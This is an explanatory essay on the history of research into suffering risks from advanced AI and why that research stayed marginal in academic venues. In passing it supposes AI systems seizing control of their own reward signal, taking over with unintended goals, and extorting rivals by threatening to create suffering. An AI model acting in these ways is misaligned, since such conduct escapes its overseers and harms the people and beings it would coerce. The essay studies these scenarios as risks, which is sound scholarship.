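# Why research on AI and large-scale suffering remained marginal in academic venues

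## What the field studies, and how to tell whether it is marginal

An s-risk, short for "suffering risk" or "risk of astronomical suffering", is a risk of far more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. Most s-risk scenarios that researchers discuss involve advanced artificial intelligence, either because AI systems might suffer in very large numbers or because they might give someone the power to make others suffer. The main research group on the subject is the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British charity that began in 2013 as a volunteer project called the Foundational Research Institute and took its present name in 2020. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with given resources and which has its own charities, funders and forums.

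Researchers in a neighbouring area study whether computer systems could have experiences that feel good or bad (digital sentience) and what people would owe them if they did (AI welfare). Their work grew from concerns that overlap with those of s-risk research. Since about 2021, work on digital sentience and AI welfare has found a place in universities and AI companies, while s-risk research has remained marginal in academia.

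### Two definitions of s-risk

The early definition of s-risks came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's map of risks, which sorts them by scope (how many individuals a bad outcome would affect) and severity (how bad it would be for each). Max Daniel explained the definition in a talk, *S-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017). A fatal car crash has terminal severity but personal scope. A chicken's life in a battery cage is arguably worse than terminal, since many people think it would be better not to bring the chicken into existence. Daniel put s-risks at the far end of both scales, about as severe as factory farming but cosmic in scope. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) used nearly the same wording and cited published estimates that allow for 10^25 minds around a single star and tens of millions of galaxies within reach.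 At that scale, even if only a small share of lives were miserable, their suffering would exceed all the suffering in Earth's history.

A large enough future would cross that threshold without anything going especially wrong. If people settled a million planets and life on each went roughly as it does on Earth today, the total suffering would eventually far exceed all past suffering, yet many people would not regard that future as a catastrophe.

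In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (2019), Vollmer, Torges and colleagues wrote that they wanted to centre the institute's definition of s-risks on the outcomes with the highest expected badness, and that they expected to change it by the end of the year. (EAF is the Effective Altruism Foundation, the Swiss charity that then ran the institute.) The new wording now appears in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), a Center on Long-Term Risk essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. It defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to the future suffering that one expects and could affect.

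The revised definition deals with the million ordinary planets, but the amount of suffering it measures events against can change. Suppose an event would cause 10^20 units of suffering and people expect about as much from all other causes, so the event is plainly significant. If they then learn of a second, unrelated event that has a 1% chance of causing 10^26 units, expected suffering rises to about 10^24 units. The first event now amounts to a ten-thousandth of that and may no longer count as an s-risk, although nothing about it has changed. Perhaps for this reason, or simply from habit, the older wording is still used. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, explains s-risks by comparison with all suffering on Earth so far.

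### Accident, conflict and malice

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023) gives an example of how an s-risk could arise by accident. A future civilisation simulates the evolution of life on many planets to learn what other intelligent species it might meet and avoid harmful encounters. Coarse simulations would hurt nobody, but more detailed ones would give better forecasts, and a sufficiently detailed one might contain creatures that feel. They would live through generations of hunger and predation, and the operators would have a reason not to intervene, since doing so would spoil the result.

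Conflict between AI systems could cause suffering in a different way. Two powerful systems might compete for the same resources when only one of them cares about suffering. The indifferent one could threaten to cause a great deal of suffering unless the other gives way, a tactic that Althaus and Gloor describe as extortion. If the compassionate system refuses, the indifferent one may carry out the threat to keep its credibility, leaving both worse off than if they had reached an agreement. The Effective Altruism Foundation said that s-risks from conflicts of this general kind were its main research subject in 2019.

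The usual example of malice is a dictator. DiGiovanni notes that Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism tend to occur together, so people who would enjoy cruelty may also be unusually keen on power and good at getting it. Advanced technology could let such a ruler inflict suffering on an enormous scale, and stable rule could let that suffering continue indefinitely.

These routes overlap. DiGiovanni groups conflict and malice as "agential" s-risks, because both involve someone causing suffering on purpose, and adds "natural" s-risks, such as wild animals suffering on distant planets where nobody intervenes. Another route is a near miss, in which designers try to make an AI system care about suffering but a mistake makes it try to cause it instead. A harmless version of this happened at OpenAI, where a bug made a language model maximise the poorly rated outputs that training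 was meant to minimise.

Researchers disagree about how likely s-risks are. Sotala and Gloor argued that they are comparable to extinction in probability as well as severity. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, partly because there is no direct evidence for them and most agents have aims other than making anyone suffer. The main argument for a higher estimate is that many routes could lead to an s-risk and one is enough. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each would give a total of nearly 10%. The argument depends on the routes being independent and their individual probabilities not being tiny, and nobody has measured either.

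### Where s-risks and existential risks part

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Daniel introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risks but rightly qualified the claim, because the two only partly overlap. A painless extinction would be an existential catastrophe without suffering, while a future in which most minds that ever live are miserable would be both an existential catastrophe and an s-risk. Althaus and Gloor give an example of an s-risk that is not existential, in which an event creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. The unhappy beings would far outnumber everyone who has ever lived, so the event is an s-risk on the older definition. But there would be ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one, and on most accounts humanity would not have lost its potential.

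Whether that last step holds depends on how "existential catastrophe" is defined, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys several, including one based on loss of potential and one based on loss of expected value. It also depends on moral views. Sotala and Gloor point out that a classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, might accept astronomical suffering in exchange for even more happiness, but would always want to avoid a future in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones across all of time.

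The difference affects which interventions help. Daniel observed that if engineers could ensure that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) shut itself down after a thousand years, this would do little to prevent extinction but would rule out suffering that lasts longer. Disaster shelters may save humanity, but they do little to change how the future goes if humanity survives.

Althaus and Gloor turned the tension into a simple test. Let H be the happiness and S the suffering that a person expects in the future, and let r be that person's exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Work that only makes survival more likely is good by that person's standards if H/S is greater than r. If H/S is 100, someone whose rate is 10 will favour such work and someone whose rate is 1,000 will not. Some prominent effective altruists privately put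 H/S at a million to one, which Althaus and Gloor thought far too high. Two people can therefore disagree about extinction because they disagree about values, forecasts or both.

### A moral view, a class of outcomes and a question about minds

People who write about s-risks often also give moral priority to reducing suffering and think that artificial minds could suffer. The institute's earlier mission page, Gloor's *Our Mission*, made reducing involuntary suffering its primary ethical focus, included possible artificial minds among those who could suffer, and set out to reduce s-risks. But a person can accept any one of these positions without the others.

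The moral view is suffering-focused ethics, a family of positions that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) supports it with cases such as a choice between flying to an empty planet to create a million happy beings and flying to an inhabited one to rescue a thousand miserable beings. Many people would choose the rescue. Most views in the family also value things other than the absence of suffering, and some of their roots lie in Buddhism and Epicureanism. Someone who holds such a view may still ignore s-risks. According to DiGiovanni, the case for prioritising them needs two further premises, that people today can predictably improve the far future and that the best way to reduce suffering there is to avoid the worst outcomes. A person who doubts the first premise can consistently give everything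 to pain relief or to helping farm animals.

Concern about s-risks also does not require suffering-focused ethics. Almost every moral view counts vast suffering as bad, and *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes as common ground that reducing s-risks is valuable if all else is equal. People disagree when money spent on s-risks could have gone to preventing extinction. Vollmer and colleagues wrote that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive, and that the best case for their priority therefore rests on fairly strong moral assumptions or on how few others work on it. S-risks do not require digital sentience either. One could arise if space settlers spread wildlife to many planets and left it to predation and disease.

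Digital sentience, finally, is in large part a factual question, and one can take it seriously without expecting a catastrophe or ranking suffering above happiness. A philosopher might conclude that computers could feel but that few ever will. Another might welcome sentient computers because of an argument, reported by DiGiovanni, that people could design digital minds for happiness more efficiently than biological ones. Experts differ on whether digital sentience is possible at all. Daniel said that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for artificial sentience in principle, but DiGiovanni calls the claim that digital minds could suffer philosophically controversial.

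The three are separable, so an academic referee can reject a paper because of one and have no problem with the others. A moral philosopher may object to the ethics, for example, and a computer scientist to the talk of feelings.

### Four kinds of outlet

Most s-risk writing has appeared as forum posts and institute reports. Anyone with an account can post on the Effective Altruism Forum or similar forums, and readers criticise the post afterwards in the comments. Institutes usually ask colleagues for feedback before they publish a report, but no outside editor can reject it. The readers are mostly people who already know the vocabulary, including donors and staff of effective altruist charities. Writers can therefore publish quickly and speak frankly, but they have little contact with anyone who finds the subject strange.

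Philosophy journals send manuscripts to outside referees, normally without the author's name, and the process can take months or years. Their readers are academic philosophers, and publishing in them counts towards a university post. Standards vary among these journals, and also among the journals on technology and the future that have published s-risk papers. Knutsson's article appeared in the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, which lists 20 February 2025 as the date of both receipt and acceptance, so the dates can't be used to tell how long the review took.

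Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Several anonymous reviewers score each paper on a fixed timetable, and the authors can reply. Workshops at the same conferences use a lighter version of this process. The audience is researchers at universities and AI companies, who look for a theorem, a method or an experiment. Authors can leave out any moral reason for doing the work without penalty.

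Company documents include policy statements, research posts and the system cards that AI developers issue with new models. Employees, including lawyers, review these documents, but no independent referee can block publication. The documents earn little academic credit, but their readers include customers, regulators and journalists. A change in company practice can also affect more AI systems, and sooner, than a journal article can.

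### Four measures of marginality

Advocates of s-risk research have always called it neglected, partly as a recruiting argument, since an extra person may achieve more where few people work. Whether a field is marginal is a simpler question, and four things in the public record help answer it.

One measure of marginality is where the work appears. This is simple to check, but searching by label can give misleading results. CLR's technical work deals largely with conflict and cooperation between AI systems, and a paper on bargaining may not mention suffering at all. A search for the term "s-risk" will miss such a paper. A search by author will find it, but may credit the field with work that the paper's readers never connected with s-risks. Neither search will find work circulated privately, such as the nine internal articles and working papers that the Effective Altruism Foundation shared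 with participants in its workshops in 2019.

Who cites the work is a better sign of whether the field is marginal, as long as we separate colleagues from outsiders and passing mentions from real use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a general overview of dangers from AI, describes s-risks and cites Althaus and Gloor's essay, but only in a section marked as an optional note. A citation count would give that mention the same weight as a paper that builds on the essay's argument.

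Another way to judge whether the field is marginal is to look at where its researchers work. University posts bring students and company posts bring access to AI systems, while jobs at small charities depend on continued donations. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours names CLR and the Center for Reducing Suffering, a smaller group, among the key organisations on s-risks, and neither is part of a university. Some individuals do have university ties, such as Knutsson, who lists both Stockholm University and the Center for Reducing Suffering as affiliations. The Effective Altruism Foundation planned for the equivalent of 7.4 full-time employees in 2020, not all of them researchers.

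The last measure is funding. The total budget, including those 7.4 positions, was $994,000. Six years later, the sums were still modest. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) set out to raise $400,000 to meet its target budget for 2026. The source of the money matters as much as the amount, because a field with few donors can shrink quickly when one loses interest. The Center's website names individual donors and four institutional ones, including Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It lists no university or government research council.

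S-risk research and digital sentience research may differ on these measures, and progress on one measure may not change the others. A company that hires someone to study the welfare of its models gives digital sentience research a paid position and a corporate sponsor, but the hire doesn't add to the journal literature. When a machine learning conference accepts a paper by s-risk researchers on bargaining, they gain a respected venue, though their readers may never learn why the work was done.

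## 2006 to 2016: personal essays and a volunteer institute

Much of the earliest writing on s-risks came from Brian Tomasik, an American who began a personal website, Essays on Reducing Suffering, as an undergraduate. In his history of the site, Tomasik traces his writing habit to an English teacher who assigned weekly philosophical journal entries in 2003. In June 2006 he sent questions to David Pearce, a philosopher who advocates abolishing suffering through technology. Pearce urged him to publish his essays online and soon reserved a domain for him.

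Tomasik was then an ordinary utilitarian who thought it important to create new happy beings. During 2006 he came to believe that no happiness could compare with the awfulness of torture. Two years later he renamed the site, then called "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism", partly because his views had changed and partly because the word "utilitarianism" put many people off. He reasoned that almost everyone supports reducing suffering. By 2013 the site had about 145 unique page views a day.

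### Space colonisation

Althaus and Gloor later credited Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) with essentially coining the term for s-risks. Tomasik revised the essay until 2019, so the current text does not show which arguments were in the original. Continual revision suited him because he often changed his mind, but it made the essay awkward for academics to cite.

Tomasik doubted that human values would steer the future, because competition might favour ruthless agents, or an AI system with a pointless goal might take over. Even if people stayed in charge, he expected space colonisation to multiply suffering. Settlers might spread wildlife or simulate it. Advanced software might contain "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger program that work enough like pain in a brain to count as suffering.

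Tomasik put the probability that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevented at about 70%. This was a personal judgement and did not count happiness. Colonists might rescue suffering animals on other planets, but he pointed out that nobody has found any, and that life on a planet's surface captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that harvested the rest could run vastly more minds, so even a low rate of suffering among them could outweigh the rescues.

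Tomasik also considered whether people should colonise space to keep crueller aliens from doing so. For example, alien colonisation might cause 1 unit of suffering and humane human colonisation 0.5. If there is an even chance that human values lose control and the result is as bad as alien colonisation, human colonisation causes 0.75 units on average. It is therefore better only if the chance that aliens would otherwise colonise space is above 75%. He found a chance that high hard to believe.

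Despite these estimates, Tomasik advised people who want to reduce suffering to let others pursue space colonisation in exchange for safeguards. He argued that outright opposition would probably fail and could make "suffering reducers" a despised group. He credited this argument to Carl Shulman, a researcher whose case for cooperation he had at first resisted.

### From a Facebook poll to an institute

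On 11 July 2013 Tomasik started a Facebook poll to name an organisation that would study future suffering, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. The Foundational Research Institute began that month. In October Tomasik left Microsoft, where he worked on the relevance of Bing's search results, to concentrate on research.

The accounts on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page show no expenses for 2013, because volunteers did all the work, and $28,422 for 2014, which might have paid one junior researcher for a year. In 2015 GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland, the two Swiss charities that preceded the Effective Altruism Foundation, carried out the institute's activities, and their accounts include its costs for that year. The institute also acquired a German base, and Sotala and Gloor gave a Berlin address in their 2017 article.

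In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, announced its first AI safety grants. Timelines lists Kaj Sotala of the Foundational Research Institute among the recipients.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, by contrast, had a university affiliation from the beginning, because Bostrom, already an academic philosopher, founded it inside Oxford in 2005. Its subject was also unconventional. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces the first phase of existential risk studies to a transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview, which hopes to overcome human limits through technology. It links the field's later expansion to effective altruism, which also supported s-risk research.

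A leading university could therefore host research on an unusual subject. It is harder to say how much being at a university helped, since the two institutes also differed in their founders' credentials and moral message. It is also unclear whether the s-risk group wanted an academic career path. University departments rarely plan to end their research, but Gloor wrote on the institute's former mission page that it would do so if further study seemed unlikely to change its recommendations, and would spend the remaining money on carrying them out.

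### Could simple learning programs matter morally?

Tomasik wrote his next major text, *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), as an academic paper. He argued that even existing reinforcement learning agents deserve a "very small but nonzero" degree of moral consideration. These agents are programs that try actions, receive numerical rewards and adjust their behaviour to collect more of them. He held that sentience comes in degrees, depending on a mind's abilities and complexity, and that these programs carry out simplified versions of operations in animal brains that bear on an animal's welfare.

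The comparison with brains rests on a formula for "prediction error", the gap between what an agent expected and what it got:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the future reward the agent expected from its previous situation, V(s′) is the future reward it expects from the new one, and γ is a discount on later rewards. For example, if the agent expected 10, receives a reward of 2 and now expects 5, with γ at 0.9, the error is 2 + 4.5 − 10, or −3.5, so the agent becomes less inclined to repeat the action. Neuroscientists have found that short bursts of dopamine in the midbrain track the same quantity.

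The step from learning to welfare is the hardest to defend. After training, dopamine spikes at the cue that predicts a reward, but the main pleasure comes from the reward itself. The closest match between brains and programs is therefore in learning, which Tomasik separates from liking. He suggests that pleasure may correspond to the reward value r, but this does not explain why a number in a program should feel like anything.

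To answer that, Tomasik turned to theories of consciousness. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely among its parts. Tomasik described a robot with sensors for light, temperature and energy that broadcasts whichever reading departs most from its usual level of reward. Because the robot roughly meets the theory's conditions, he concluded that it is marginally sentient. A critic could just as easily conclude that the theory, put so loosely, leaves something out. Tomasik argued that readers who think consciousness is all or nothing should still give some probability to such programs having experiences that matter.

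Within about two years of the paper's publication, machine learning researchers and a large funder were considering whether software could suffer. The paper inspired Daniel Filan, Buck Shlegeris, Jan Leike, Mayank Daswani and others to found People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the group. Leike later led alignment research at OpenAI. In October 2016, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy interviewed Tomasik for an investigation into which beings matter morally.

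### Bostrom's "mind crime"

Bostrom (2014) brought a similar idea to far more people in *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press. He used the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of morally significant processes inside a computer. For instance, an AI system might predict human behaviour by simulating people in such detail that the simulations were conscious. The forum's entry on *Malignant AI failure mode* lists mind crime as one of Bostrom's three types of catastrophic failure. In the other two, an AI system fulfils its goal in a way its programmers did not intend, or turns much of the accessible universe into equipment for pursuing that goal.

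Mind crime overlaps with Tomasik's sentient simulations and suffering subroutines. Unlike the category of s-risks, it excludes the suffering of wild animals on distant planets and wars between AI systems. It also covers some acts that cause no suffering, since deleting a contented simulated person could count as mistreatment. The concept does not require giving suffering special moral weight. Bostrom listed it among several ways an AI project could go wrong, so readers could take it seriously without deciding whether preventing suffering matters more than preserving humanity.

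### Designing AI to fail less badly

Writers at the institute wanted to compare failures by how much suffering each would cause. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) argued that a utopia would be difficult to achieve because the right people would have to build the first superintelligent system, work out what values it should have, find a way to give it those values and avoid many technical mistakes. Gloor thought it might be much easier to steer away from the worst outcomes.

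The paper sorted bad outcomes by how much control the designers had. The designers might succeed completely but have bad values, such as a wish to punish their enemies. They might also narrowly miss a good goal, or lose control altogether and leave a system with a goal nobody intended.

If humans lost control of an AI system, Gloor expected most of the suffering to come from what the system did in pursuit of its goal, such as running simulations or building sentient workers. A system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible would have reason to put few resources into anything else, while one that only had to protect a single paperclip could do so with very little, leaving enormous resources for research and defence. The modest goal might therefore lead to more suffering. Gloor thought that reinforcement learning systems that seized control of their own reward signal would behave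 much like the system protecting one paperclip, and that safety work on them might be especially valuable. The argument is fragile because, as Gloor noted, a protector might make a deal with a maximiser and pursue maximisation too.

One proposed safeguard was a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that would take over if the system's main goal failed certain safety criteria. The designers would need criteria that people with different values could accept, and they would have to ensure that the backup started only when it should. Gloor offered these ideas as preliminary and left the detailed study for later.

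### The case for priority, with numbers

Three months later the Center on Long-Term Risk essay by Althaus and Gloor made the general case for working on s-risks. In outline, the argument runs:

1. The future may contain far more minds than have existed so far.
2. There is a real chance that many of them will suffer terribly.
3. Preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, at least to some degree.
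4. People today can make the worst futures less likely, perhaps more easily than they can secure the best ones.
5. Very few people are trying, so additional work should achieve more.
6. People who accept all this should therefore give s-risks priority over extinction.

For the fourth step, Althaus and Gloor compared creating a happy future to hitting a bull's-eye and said that avoiding a class of terrible outcomes requires less precision. But it still requires knowing which actions make those outcomes less likely, and the essay offers no evidence that anyone knows this. On the fifth, they suggested that people neglect s-risks because thinking about vast suffering is demoralising, while work against extinction also appeals to the wish to survive. If so, easy opportunities may remain, but neglect is not a reason to work on s-risks if people avoid them because they see nothing useful to do.

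An invented example shows how much depends on the third step. Suppose a sum of money could cut the probability of extinction by 1 percentage point, and that the future it would save contains 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. The same sum spent on s-risks could cut the chance of an outcome with 100 units of suffering by 0.1 percentage points. Let w be the exchange rate from Althaus and Gloor's test, in units of happiness per unit of suffering. The work to prevent extinction is then worth 0.01 × (100 − w), and the s-risk work 0.001 × 100w, or 0.1w.

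| Weight on suffering (w) | Value of extinction work | Value of s-risk work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 200 | −1 | 20 |

Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally should fund the extinction work, which does almost ten times as much good by that standard. The two options are about equal when w, the weight given to suffering relative to happiness, is 9. Preventing extinction counts as harmful when w is above 100, because the saved future contains 100 times as much happiness as suffering.

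The forecasts matter just as much. If the s-risk work were ten times less effective, w would have to reach 50 for the options to be equal. If it were ten times more effective, even someone who gave suffering no extra weight would very slightly prefer it. Nobody has good estimates of these effects.

Althaus and Gloor urged people focused on suffering to work closely with those trying to prevent extinction. But the bottom rows of the table suggest a conclusion that philosophers had cited for decades as an objection to views focused on suffering.

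### The world-destroyer objection

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, had proposed that people should demand "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart (1958) replied with a thought experiment in *Negative Utilitarianism*. A ruler has a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If people live on, some will certainly suffer, and if only suffering counts, the happiness people would lose by dying is no reason to spare them. The ruler would therefore have a duty to use the weapon, which Smart thought plainly wicked.

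Popper had paired his rule with two others, against tyranny and for tolerating the tolerant, and a world-destroyer might violate both. Smart argued that these rules would have to give way, because tyranny is bad largely for the misery it later causes, and nobody would be left to suffer after the weapon was used. According to Ord (2013), in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Popper answered that he had meant only a rule of thumb for public policy. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart (1989), agreed in *Negative utilitarianism* that readers should be charitable and not attribute the theory to Popper. He also recalled that the philosophers H. B. Acton and John Watkins had both rejected it at a symposium.

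The objection was therefore established in philosophy long before anyone wrote about s-risks. Ord, a philosopher active in effective altruism, wrote in 2013 that mainstream philosophers treat negative utilitarianism as a "non-starter" and that he knew of none who had ever supported it. He was writing for friends in the movement who held the view, so the institute's founders faced this objection from allies as well as academics.

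The verdict was a little too sweeping. Knutsson (2019) points out in *The world destruction argument* that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius published the same objection in 1955, and raised it against his own theory, on which no amount of good can outweigh some evils. That theory resembles one of the versions of negative utilitarianism that Ord sets out to refute. Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, found no satisfactory version based on pleasure and pain but thought that two based on preferences deserved further study.

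Ord also criticized the milder view in the worked example, on which happiness counts but suffering counts for more. He argued that happiness and suffering have no obvious common unit, so it is unclear what a weight of 9 means. If the unit is how much each contributes to a person's own wellbeing, a choice that makes people better off can be wrong under the theory. Suppose that everyone would accept 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness. With a weight of 9, the suffering counts as 45 against 10 for the happiness, so the trade would be wrong even though it benefits everyone.

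A defender can answer that s-risks are rarely like this, because those who suffer would usually not be those who benefit. Popper objected in particular to outweighing one person's pain with another's pleasure. This reply explains why someone might refuse such trades between people, but it does not justify a weight that applies equally within a single life.

Knutsson defended negative utilitarianism by arguing that Smart's objection also applies to traditional utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise happiness minus suffering. Under that view, it would also be right to kill everyone if they could be replaced with beings whose total wellbeing was slightly higher. Dale Jamieson had described a version of this argument in 1984, but philosophers barely mentioned it afterwards, while they kept citing the one against negative utilitarianism. Knutsson concluded that the objection gives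 no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism. His argument has less force against philosophers who think that killing is wrong whatever its consequences, since they can reject both theories.

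## 2015 to 2026: papers in philosophy and futures journals, and who cites them

Knutsson's reply to the world-destroyer objection came out in the philosophy journal *Inquiry* in August 2019, after six months of review. By then, s-risks themselves had been a journal topic for almost two years. Some of the later papers were by people connected with the institute, and others were by philosophers with no obvious stake in it. Their conclusions differ on many points, including whether a machine must be conscious to suffer.

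### Is astronomical suffering as urgent as extinction?

Sotala and Gloor published the institute's case in 2017 in *Informatica*, a Slovenian computing journal. Two anonymous reviewers commented on it. The section on how a superintelligent AI could cause suffering reprinted material from Gloor's 2016 report. Academics could now cite a journal for ideas that had existed only on the institute's website.

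They argued that a risk deserves work if the outcome would be severe, if it has a reasonable chance of happening and if somebody can reduce its chance or severity. Their argument about severity started from a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, in which a majority rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. They suggested that civilisations might likewise meet fates worse than extinction. The analogy is loose, because the patients were mostly imagining these conditions and because a civilisation has no single point of view from which to prefer extinction.

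Most usefully, the article distinguishes three kinds of outcome. A civilisation of 10^24 people in which one in a million lives in agony would be an "astronomical suffering outcome" even if everyone else were happy, because the 10^18 sufferers would vastly outnumber all the humans who have ever lived. In a "net suffering outcome", people with mostly miserable lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a "pan-generational" one, the miserable are the majority of everyone who will ever live.

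An argument can make a net suffering outcome unlikely without ruling out suffering on a vast scale. Carl Shulman had suggested that an advanced civilisation might build computers that produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible from each unit of energy. If both take the same energy to produce, even a slight preference for kindness would lead to more pleasure than suffering. Suppose the civilisation spends 1% of its energy on pleasure and 0.5% on suffering. Pleasure outweighs suffering overall, but the 0.5% could still contain more misery than Earth's entire history. Sotala and Gloor accepted that Shulman's argument makes net suffering unlikely, but argued that the amount of suffering could still be astronomical. They added that somebody might create suffering to extort concessions from those who want to prevent it.

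Sotala and Gloor also set out the more hopeful view of Ben West, who had argued that people are "not evil, just lazy". He reasoned that factory farming exists because it produces meat cheaply, so cheaper cultured meat could end it. West conceded that the wish for efficiency could still lead to suffering, for example in simulated game worlds full of sentient characters. Elsewhere in the article, Sotala and Gloor pointed out that a popular game like this might create very many victims for each player.

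The article's boldest claim, which DiGiovanni later disputed, is that s-risks are about as probable as extinction. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the 2017 claim covers all three kinds of outcome and DiGiovanni's lower estimate covers only the worst. But Sotala and Gloor supported their claim by listing routes to disaster, which does not establish a probability to compare with that of extinction. DiGiovanni's defence of the field relies more on how few people work in it, which is a safer argument because it holds even if s-risks are improbable.

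They only partly resolved a tension in their practical advice. They recommended ordinary alignment research, which tries to give AI systems human values, because most people do not want a future full of suffering. But they also warned of "flawed realisation", in which a system gets human values nearly right and the remaining error has terrible results. Victorian doctors opposed anaesthesia in childbirth partly because it might cause improper dreams, and a system that learned its values from history could pick up similar priorities. Alignment research that nearly succeeds could therefore be worse than none, since a system with slightly wrong human values might cause more suffering than one with entirely alien goals.

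One remedy, proposed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is never to give a system a complete description, V, of what humans value. A single sign error could turn a program that maximises V into one that maximises −V, and an extortionist could use V to work out which threats would hurt most. Without V, neither the faulty program nor the extortionist could easily find the worst outcomes. Sotala and Gloor noted that a backup goal of reducing suffering has a similar weakness, because rival systems would then have a reason to create suffering in order to control the system with that goal.

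### Settling space and creating new people

Bostrom had proposed "maxipok", the rule that people should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He rejected the rival rule "maximin", under which people should choose the action with the best worst case. He argued that if the worst case is extinction, following maximin means acting as though extinction were certain, so people might as well start partying. Sotala and Gloor pointed out that this argument fails if some outcomes are worse than extinction. People following maximin would then try to avoid those outcomes, which is fairly sensible.

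In *Space colonization and suffering risks*, published in the journal *Futures*, Torres (2018) went further and argued that people should put off settling space for as long as they can. Torres drew on Thomas Hobbes, who thought that without a ruler strong enough to punish aggression, even peaceable people would attack one another out of fear. Torres argued that settlers around different stars would drift apart in biology and belief, and that no government could police them, since a message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Deterrence would also be unreliable, because future weapons might destroy a victim before it could retaliate.

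In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Cirkovic (2018) accepted that s-risks belong in any strategic discussion of humanity's future in space. But he found Torres's Hobbesian picture largely flawed, and thought the greater danger was that people would take such scepticism about colonization too seriously and delay or prevent human flourishing. Distance seems to make neighbours not only hard to police but also slow to attack, and to leave them with less to fight over. Torres's argument therefore also depends on settlers being frightened enough to strike first at people they can barely observe.

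Knutsson reached a similarly cautious conclusion in the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* in 2025, without relying on Hobbes. He took his premises from the ethics of risk, which asks when one person may expose another to danger. Philosophers such as Sven Ove Hansson and Christian Munthe hold that doing so always needs a justification, and a better one if the possible harm is extreme, if the person has not consented or if the benefit goes to someone else. Knutsson puts particular weight on whether the benefit is "pure", meaning that it relieves nothing bad. For example, a driver may go slightly too fast to get a badly injured stranger to hospital, even though this adds to the danger for pedestrians, but may not do so to make a passenger's pleasure more intense.

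Knutsson argued that creating happy lives across the galaxy has all of these features. The victims of this gamble could not consent to it, and they would not be the people who stood to gain, because a terrible future and a wonderful one would have such different histories that different individuals would live in them. He concluded that measures against extinction should generally not raise the risk of severe large-scale suffering. Preventing wars would meet this condition.

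This is probably the most accessible philosophical case for the field's priorities, because a reader who rejects negative utilitarianism can still accept it. But the argument may also rule out having children, since parents expose a child to some risk of terrible suffering without its consent. Knutsson could reply that the child who bears the risk also stands to gain, but parents can expect later descendants too, some of whom will have dreadful lives while others have good ones. Survival also offers more than pure benefits, because later generations might relieve suffering by curing diseases or helping wild animals, and extinction would end that work.

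His earlier article in *Inquiry* bears on the same question, since people could fill the universe with happy beings by replacing those who already exist. Suppose humanity's future holds 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and somebody could kill everyone and create machines whose future holds 300 and 50. Traditional utilitarianism counts only happiness minus suffering, so it favours the machines by 250 to 90. If those are the only two options, negative utilitarianism forbids the killing, because suffering would rise from 10 to 50. Knutsson used such cases to answer the reply that traditional utilitarianism at least recommends killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Nobody has explained how to count possible situations, and in some of them only traditional utilitarianism recommends the killing.

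In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) still described the implied duty to end all sentient life as the traditional rebuttal to negative utilitarianism. He tried to avoid this objection by basing the theory on frustrated needs instead of pain.

### Should anyone build a machine that might feel?

The papers on AI suffering start from different ideas of what suffering is. Umbrello and Sorgner (2019), in *Nonconscious Cognitive Suffering*, considered AI systems with bodies and proposed that at least one kind of suffering could occur without awareness. They drew on the literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles, who holds that much of the thinking people use to interpret and respond to the world happens without awareness. If Umbrello and Sorgner are right, a very wide range of machines could suffer, but most people would doubt that a process nobody experiences is suffering. The journal *Philosophies*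 accepted the article 15 days after submission and published it in a special issue on embodied AI.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, assumes the opposite, that only conscious beings can suffer. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*, he called for a global ban until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Like the s-risk researchers, he had first made his case outside peer review, in lectures and general publications over more than a decade.

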